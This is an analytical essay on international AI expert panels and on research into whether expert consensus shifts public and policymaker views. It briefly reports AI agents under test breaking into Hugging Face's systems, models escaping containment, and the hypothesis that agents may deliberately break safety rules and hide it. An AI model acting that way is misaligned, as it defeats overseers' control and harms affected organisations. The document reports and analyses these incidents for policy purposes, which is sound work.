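Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments can filter the panel's findings. The UN answers in the FAQ that the findings need no UN review or approval and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. However, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy agenda, coordinates that secretariat. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that member states had not wanted to give that office the job.

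Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel gives most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, the research interests of some of its best-known members. This charge is weaker, because only two of the report's eight general findings are mainly about testing and controlling advanced systems. Most of the others concern the concentration of AI development, unequal access, disinformation and human rights. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build the systems. The definition does describe only machines that "perceive, learn and act", though elsewhere the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions.

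Tucker and colleagues want the panel to define what counts as consensus, publish summaries of its meetings and present competing scientific views side by side. They also propose a common fund for donations and a standing committee to handle conflicts of interest. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that first proposed the panel, so at least some of this criticism comes from supporters of the idea.

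The panel could adopt several of these changes without outside approval. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed operating rules and passed a vague resolution instead. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write the panel's rules of procedure. The 2027 report will be the first full assessment produced under those rules.

### The case for the UN design

Speed is the design's clearest advantage. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the incident on 21 September, when an IPCC-style process would still have been collecting nominations for authors. The panel announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

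The panel also handled uncertainty better in the brief than it had in July. It offered two interpretations of the incident. The "default" one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that the way developers now train agents may give them their own goals and lead them to break safety rules deliberately and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. Having both interpretations helps officials because each calls for a different response. The brief would be more useful if the panel had reported how many members favoured each.

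Publishing quickly leaves less time for checking. The panel describes its meetings in detail but mentions no outside review before publication, and the July report contains slips that a reviewer would probably have caught. The summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy makes the comparison with 1940 and only for the United States. The report puts the rise in monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser at 1,000%, but its own figures, from 20 to 30 fixes up to 423, imply at least 1,300%. The disclaimer about consensus describes the members' agreement as "not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". None of these errors changes a conclusion, but the IPCC's glacier claim was also a detail in a long chapter, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scrutiny than the annual reports.

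The UN panel's regional balance has brought in evidence that a panel drawn from a few rich countries might have missed. Its members cite machine translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". They add that safeguards designed for English-speaking users may not catch mobile-money scams in East African languages. According to Euronews (2026), Guterres welcomed the panel because it would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

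Nationality quotas do less to spread members across institutions. No country can have more than two members, and the United States has two, both university professors. But at least five other members work in the United States, and the four employees of big American companies are listed under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. The panel therefore has close links to the American technology industry, but no member's biography mentions a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the panel most needs to understand.

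The third advantage is distance from governments. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any such influence. As a result, no state can veto a sentence or delay a report. The members have also promised, as UN "experts on mission", not to take instructions from any government. But a government that never approved the findings can ignore them more easily, and the panel has published too little to show how often that will happen.

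The UN panel operates at a distance from governments but still lacks access to AI companies. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it has no power to demand unpublished results. For example, its account of what Anthropic's Mythos model can do in cybersecurity cites Anthropic's own announcement and a post by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, about working with the model. The panel warns that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share.

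### One chair, two reports

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. This overlap is useful because few people have more experience of running an international assessment of AI, and because it makes the two projects less likely to contradict each other by accident. He is also a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board and co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI systems.

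The overlap also makes the two assessments poorer checks on each other. The UN panel's July report cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report at least seven times, including for the idea that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". An official should not count agreement between them as two separate confirmations. By the formula for the effective number of experts, two reports whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 2 / 1.6 = 1.25 independent ones. The 0.6 is an illustration, but a correlation near zero is implausible because the assessments share a chair and sources.

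One member of a 40-person panel has little effect on its average opinion, but a chair has more influence, because chairs help to choose topics, run meetings and speak to the press. An official who doubts Bengio's views on catastrophic risk, or wants to test them, would learn more from a report led by someone else.

### The EU panel and its alerts

The EU's panel has a narrower task than the other two. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Every EU country must have at least one member, no country can have more than three, and at least 80% of members must come from the EU and closely associated countries. The Commission took applications in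 summer 2025 and appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026.

The European Commission's panel has much stricter rules on conflicts of interest than the UN's. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and that the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The UN panel's members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta could not serve on the Commission's panel. A former employee could, but readers would be able to check that person's declaration.

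The panel has two formal powers. If at least a third of the members agree, they can ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a company. The AI Office may refuse. If a simple majority agrees, the panel can issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal test for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets that test if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and ask the company to change it, but does not require it to act.

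These thresholds give a minority some influence. Suppose 24 of the 60 members suspect a new model could help an attacker disable a power grid. They have more than the 20 votes needed to seek documents but fewer than the 31 needed for an alert. If the documents support their suspicion, the 24 can use that evidence to persuade seven colleagues. A panel that could act only by majority would have to decide before seeing the evidence.

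The panel's first known contribution to enforcement was to help the AI Office question OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members then contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to the two companies. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert, which may have been unnecessary because the Office was already investigating.

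That is a promising start for a panel less than six months old. The UN panel could only analyse what was known about the Hugging Face incident, whereas the EU panel helped question the company whose agents were responsible. But contributing questions is a small task, and the companies' answers are not yet public. The EU panel was still defining its initial work on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control when it first met in person on 23 November.

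The EU panel has its own version of the problem with quotas. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names the chair as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge, four other panel members belong or used to belong to the same centre. But only ten of the 1,770 possible pairs among the panel's 60 members lie within this group, so even if the five always made identical errors, the average correlation between members' errors would rise by less than 0.01. As with Bengio, the more important question is how much the chair shapes the agenda.

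The EU panel also comes closest to having inside access to the companies, because the AI Office can appoint its members to evaluate models. It is less clear whether they can evaluate systems that a company uses only internally, since the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market. Members must also keep what they learn confidential, so the public might find out that the panel had asked about a dangerous model but never see the evidence behind its advice.

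## Whether panel findings change minds and decisions

A panel with good members, carefully worded questions and accurate answers may still have no effect, because people have to believe its findings before they act on them. In 2012 the American radio programme Planet Money drew up a mock presidential platform of policies on which economists with different political views agreed. The platform found no support in focus groups. Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, investigated whether this was due to the programme's choice of policies or was a general pattern.

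### The gap between economists and the public

Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales put simplified versions of 19 statements from the IGM panel to samples of about 1,000 American households. On average, the share of economists who agreed with a statement differed from the public's share by 35 percentage points. Zingales was a member of the panel and a director of the initiative that ran it.

| Statement, shortened | Economists who agree | Public who agree | Gap in points |
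|---|---|---|---|
| School vouchers would benefit most students | 51% | 56% | 5 |
| The 2009 stimulus will do more good than harm | 53% | 43% | 9 |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 92% | 46% | 46 |
| The NAFTA trade agreement made Americans better off | 95% | 46% | 48 |
| "Buy American" rules create factory jobs | 11% | 76% | 64 |
| A fuel tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 93% | 23% | 70 |

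The gap between the economists and the public tended to be widest where the economists agreed most with one another. It grew by about four points for every ten-point fall in the share of economists who were uncertain. But some of this pattern is arithmetic and would appear even if the public were guessing. If the public split evenly on every statement, a unanimous panel would be 50 points away from it, while an evenly split panel would match it.

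To test whether people lacked information, Sapienza and Zingales told a new sample that "nearly all economic experts agree" before asking about three of the statements. Agreement rose from 23% to 26% on the fuel tax and from 46% to 51% on NAFTA. It fell from 55% to 43% on the statement that hardly anyone can predict stock prices. With samples of this size, chance could explain the change on the fuel tax but probably not the other two changes.

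### Testing their explanation on the fuel tax

Sapienza and Zingales concluded that economists answer such statements literally and take the usual assumptions of economics for granted, while the public doubts those assumptions. An economist who calls a fuel tax the cheaper policy probably assumes that the government will return the revenue to taxpayers. Drivers who expect the government to keep the money see only a higher price at the pump. The public did understand the alternative, since 70% expected car standards to make cars more expensive.

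The researchers then asked people who preferred car standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to cut their other taxes to make up for the fuel tax. Only 17% said they would. Of the rest, 51% did not trust the government to keep the promise and 14% did not trust experts.

As a rough estimate from these figures, doubts about the rebate could account for a little over half of the 70-point gap between economists and the public. About 64% of the public rejected the statement on the fuel tax. If all of them preferred car standards, the promise of a rebate would win over 17% of them, or 11% of the public. A promise that people trusted would win over another 27% of the public (0.64 × 0.83 × 0.51). Agreement would then rise from 23% to about 60%, still well below the economists' 93%. The doubts may explain less of the gap than this, because people may mention distrust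 of government to justify a view they hold for other reasons.

Differences in wording probably explain some of the rest. According to Sapienza and Zingales's online appendix, *Economic Experts vs. Average Americans*, the economists judged a tax on the carbon content of fuels, while the public judged a tax on gasoline. A carbon tax also covers coal-fired power stations, where emissions may be cheaper to cut, so someone could consistently accept the economists' statement and reject the public's.

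The two statements about the stimulus show a different problem. Almost all the economists agreed that it had lowered unemployment, but only about half thought its benefits would exceed its costs. The public gave nearly the same answer to both. The first statement is literally true even if the $800 billion stimulus created only one job. Sapienza and Zingales warned that someone could publish only the answer to the first and let readers mistake it for an answer to the second. They therefore advised against using the panel's answers as a policy tool.

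### Newer comparisons

In *The People and the Experts*, Nordhaus and Rivers (2023) put identical questions to 36 members of the Chicago panel and 2,056 members of the public. They scored answers from −1 to +1, with +1 for full agreement with the expert view. On the benefits of free trade, the economists averaged 0.62 and the public −0.04, so different wording cannot fully explain the gap between economists and the public.

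Nordhaus and Rivers think the public knows little economics and falls back on ideology, politics and religion. On average, a quarter of the public answered "don't know", and about 15% changed their answer when the researchers reversed a question. But the study counted an answer about economics as correct if it matched the panel's opinion, which assumes that people had no good reasons to doubt the panel. Trust in institutions was also among the best predictors of people's answers to 12 of 15 questions, which fits Sapienza and Zingales's explanation at least as well as Nordhaus and Rivers's.

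The question about AI shows how much an unstated assumption can affect even experts' answers. In 2019, 42% of the panel agreed that robots and AI would substantially increase long-term unemployment, and 24% disagreed. In 2022, only 16% agreed with a similar statement and 75% disagreed. The 2019 statement began "Holding labor market institutions and job training fixed", a phrase Nordhaus and Rivers dropped from the later version to make it simpler. They describe the change in answers as a sharp swing, but an economist who expects training to adapt could agree with the first version and reject the second without changing their mind.

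Economics Observatory reports a smaller study of ten statements, with only 100 members of the public. The average gap between economists and the public was 25 percentage points, counting only people who had an opinion. On the Chicago panel's 2023 statement about AI and income growth, 96% of economists with an opinion agreed, compared with 51% of the public with an opinion. But more than half of each group had no opinion, and including them reduces the gap from about 45 points to 22.

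### When reporting a consensus changes beliefs

Research on science communication seems more encouraging. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments in which people learned that scientists agree about climate change, genetically modified food or vaccination. A single message raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations and their own belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. The second effect would move a person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 55th. The effects were similar for climate change and genetically modified food, but too few experiments covered vaccination to draw a conclusion about it.

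Sapienza and Zingales's results can be converted to roughly the same unit, if opinions follow a bell curve.

| Message | Change in people's own belief |
|---|---|
| Scientists agree (43 experiments) | 0.12 |
| Economists agree that NAFTA helped Americans | 0.13 |
| Economists agree that a fuel tax is cheaper | 0.10 |
| Economists agree that stock prices are hard to predict | −0.31 |

On two of the three economic statements, the effect was about the same size as in the science experiments. The two groups of researchers disagree partly about how to describe it. Sapienza and Zingales say that answers changed "very little", while van Stekelenburg and colleagues call the effect small but consider the messages an effective way to change beliefs. The effect did differ for the statement about stock prices, and the data do not explain why.

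The subject matter also differs. Whether humans are warming the climate is a question of fact, and people can accept the answer without trusting the government to do anything. Messages have a weaker effect on views about policy. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with more than 10,000 participants, the messages slightly increased belief and worry but had no direct effect on support for public action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concludes that the messages do increase support indirectly, by changing beliefs and emotions. Both findings could be right, because an effect that passes through several steps is hard to detect. If a message raises belief by 0.12 and half of that carries over to support, a study would need more than 4,000 people in each group to detect the resulting 0.06 reliably.

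Messages about policy can even backfire. *Can Evidence Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy* reports experiments on Americans between 2018 and 2022 in which people who read about the benefits of trade became more protectionist. The researchers suspect that the information reminded participants of job losses and China. *Learning About Trade* (She, 2023) finds instead that expert information made Americans' beliefs about trade more accurate and affected their policy views only through those beliefs. A panel's staff could test a summary on a few hundred readers before publishing it, since the effect of the same facts may depend on their wording.

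It is also doubtful that people are responding to expertise. In *Economists and public opinion*, Johnston and Ballard (2016) told Americans how economists' opinions divided on five issues. Views changed by a small to moderate amount, and more on technical issues than on symbolic ones. But they changed more when the researchers attributed the same consensus to ordinary members of the public. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) also found that people revised their beliefs no more for economists than for the public. Some of the effect may therefore come from a wish to agree with the majority. In the second study, however, economists did gain more influence after an exercise that made participants realise how little they could explain.

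### What officials do with evidence

Officials are a panel's main audience. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) found that American officials know more facts than the public but are just as divided by party. But in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts* (Lee, 2021), local and state policymakers who were shown established expert findings on three policy debates changed their beliefs and preferences in the direction of the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts* (Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, 2024) reran the analysis and got almost identical results. This confirms the calculations but doesn't show that other officials would respond the same way.

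*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil that provide the best evidence on actual decisions. In the first, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could exchange some for the results of a study on early childhood programmes. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and more for larger studies. After seeing the results, officials on average moved their estimates towards them, but about a quarter did not change their estimates.

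The second experiment involved 1,818 mayors at a convention. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute talk about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and 38% of those invited came. One to two years later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors weren't invited were using such letters. Attending the talk raised a municipality's chance of using them by ten percentage points. Being invited raised it by only about four points, because most of the invited mayors didn't attend.

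This is a large effect for a short talk, though Hjort and colleagues concede that a plain recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well. The conditions were also favourable. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, mayors could adopt them without anyone's agreement, and the event was hosted by an organisation of municipalities that they trusted. A law on frontier AI would have none of these advantages. Economists widely support carbon taxes, but according to the sociology blog Work in Progress, that has not made the taxes easier to sell politically.

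Legislators also respond to briefings. The political scientist Adam Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 bills in a Southern state legislature and briefed roughly 75 members on four randomly chosen bills each. Zelizer could then compare legislators' positions on bills they had and had not been briefed on. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presents the study as an optimistic account of lawmakers.

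The closest experiment on AI measured attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 American state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some received expert information with a fact sheet, and some received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received only basic information about the organisation that sent the email. Stories increased clicks and webinar sign-ups by 30% compared with the basic email, and expert information did about equally well. A panel could therefore attract more readers by opening a report with a real case. But clicking on a link doesn't show that a legislator changed their mind, and a memorable case may be unusual.

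Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave officials a panel's forecasts about AI and measured whether their decisions changed. The closest recent evidence is a survey of 111 American national security professionals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* quotes its lead author as saying that many of them had revised their predictions about AI in the previous few months. However, a survey cannot show whether expert panels, news or their own use of AI persuaded them.

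### Facts only, or recommendations too

People who want panels to keep to facts and options argue that experts have no special authority over trade-offs. Voters can remove a minister who accepts too much risk, but not a panel. Recommendations may also damage trust in the facts. The Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks, notes that people often don't separate economists' views on what a policy would do from their views on whether it is desirable. If a panel recommends strict regulation, opponents may assume that its members exaggerated the risks to support their case. Johnston and Ballard similarly found that, on symbolic issues, people used their trust or distrust of economists to defend opinions they already held.

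Supporters of recommendations reply that officials have to choose a policy, and that correct answers to narrow questions may not help them choose. The 92% vote that the stimulus lowered unemployment did not settle whether Congress should pass another one. Panel members have often thought about how the answers to such questions combine, and a minister who has only an hour is unlikely to do that better.

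They also deny that experts can keep values out of their factual findings. Suppose a panel must decide whether to declare a model dangerous. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the panel should declare the model dangerous whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The apparently factual statement "this model is dangerous" therefore depends on how the panel weighs the two mistakes, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

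A panel can avoid this problem by publishing the probability and letting officials set the threshold, but it still has to choose which outcomes to ask about. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, defined a major AI harm for LEAP's members by deaths and financial damage. Choosing those harms over a slow loss of privacy was a value judgement. Supporters of recommendations are therefore right that values enter early. Separating the probability from the threshold still helps, because officials can question a value judgement more easily when they can see it.

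The timing of a question may matter as much as its type. Econlib (2012) suggested that the Chicago panel vote on policies that politicians are likely to debate in five or ten years, to reduce political bias and groupthink. The audience may also be more open then, because Johnston and Ballard found opinion easier to move on technical issues than on symbolic ones.

### Splitting a question about licensing

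Suppose a government is considering a law requiring a licence to train any AI model above a certain size. A Chicago-style poll might include the statement that licensing "would reduce the risk of serious harm from AI". A member who expects a tiny reduction could agree and still oppose the law, just as economists could credit the stimulus with lowering unemployment and still doubt it was worth the cost. The table breaks the question of licensing into parts, with invented answers.

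| Type | Question | Panel's median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | What share of last year's most capable models exceeded the size limit? | 90% |
| Forecast | What is the chance of an AI disaster within five years without licensing? | 10% |
| Forecast | What is it with licensing by a well-staffed agency? | 7% |
| Forecast | What is it with licensing by an understaffed agency? | 9.5% |
| Forecast | How much would delays to useful products cost? | $40 billion |
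| Value | How bad must a disaster be to justify that cost? | For officials to decide |

Officials can use the forecasts to calculate a break-even point, which is how much harm the average disaster must do for licensing to be worth $40 billion. A well-staffed agency cuts the risk by three percentage points, so the break-even point is $40 billion / 0.03, or about $1.3 trillion. An understaffed agency cuts the risk by only half a point, which raises the break-even point to $8 trillion. An official who thinks the two kinds of agency are equally likely should expect a cut of 1.75 points and a break-even point of about $2.3 trillion.

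Judging whether a disaster would be that bad partly requires another forecast, of how many people would die and how much damage it would do. It also requires a value judgement about how to weigh those losses against $40 billion of delayed products. If a government counts each death as a loss of $10 million, the break-even point is about 130,000 deaths for the well-staffed agency and 800,000 for the understaffed one. Officials, not the panel, would have to decide whether $10 million is the right figure and how much weight to give to people who are not yet born.

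Some value judgments remain hidden in the other rows. The $40 billion figure counts a delayed cancer drug and a delayed advertising tool equally if they are worth the same amount of money. The table also leaves out the possibility that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. Members should be able to add a row for that before anyone votes.

The panel could then publish its members' recommendations alongside the table, with each member's assumptions. Two members who put the same value on lives might disagree about licensing because one expects a well-staffed agency and the other expects an understaffed one. The table would show that they disagree about whether the government can carry out the policy. Many drivers who rejected the fuel tax had the same doubt.
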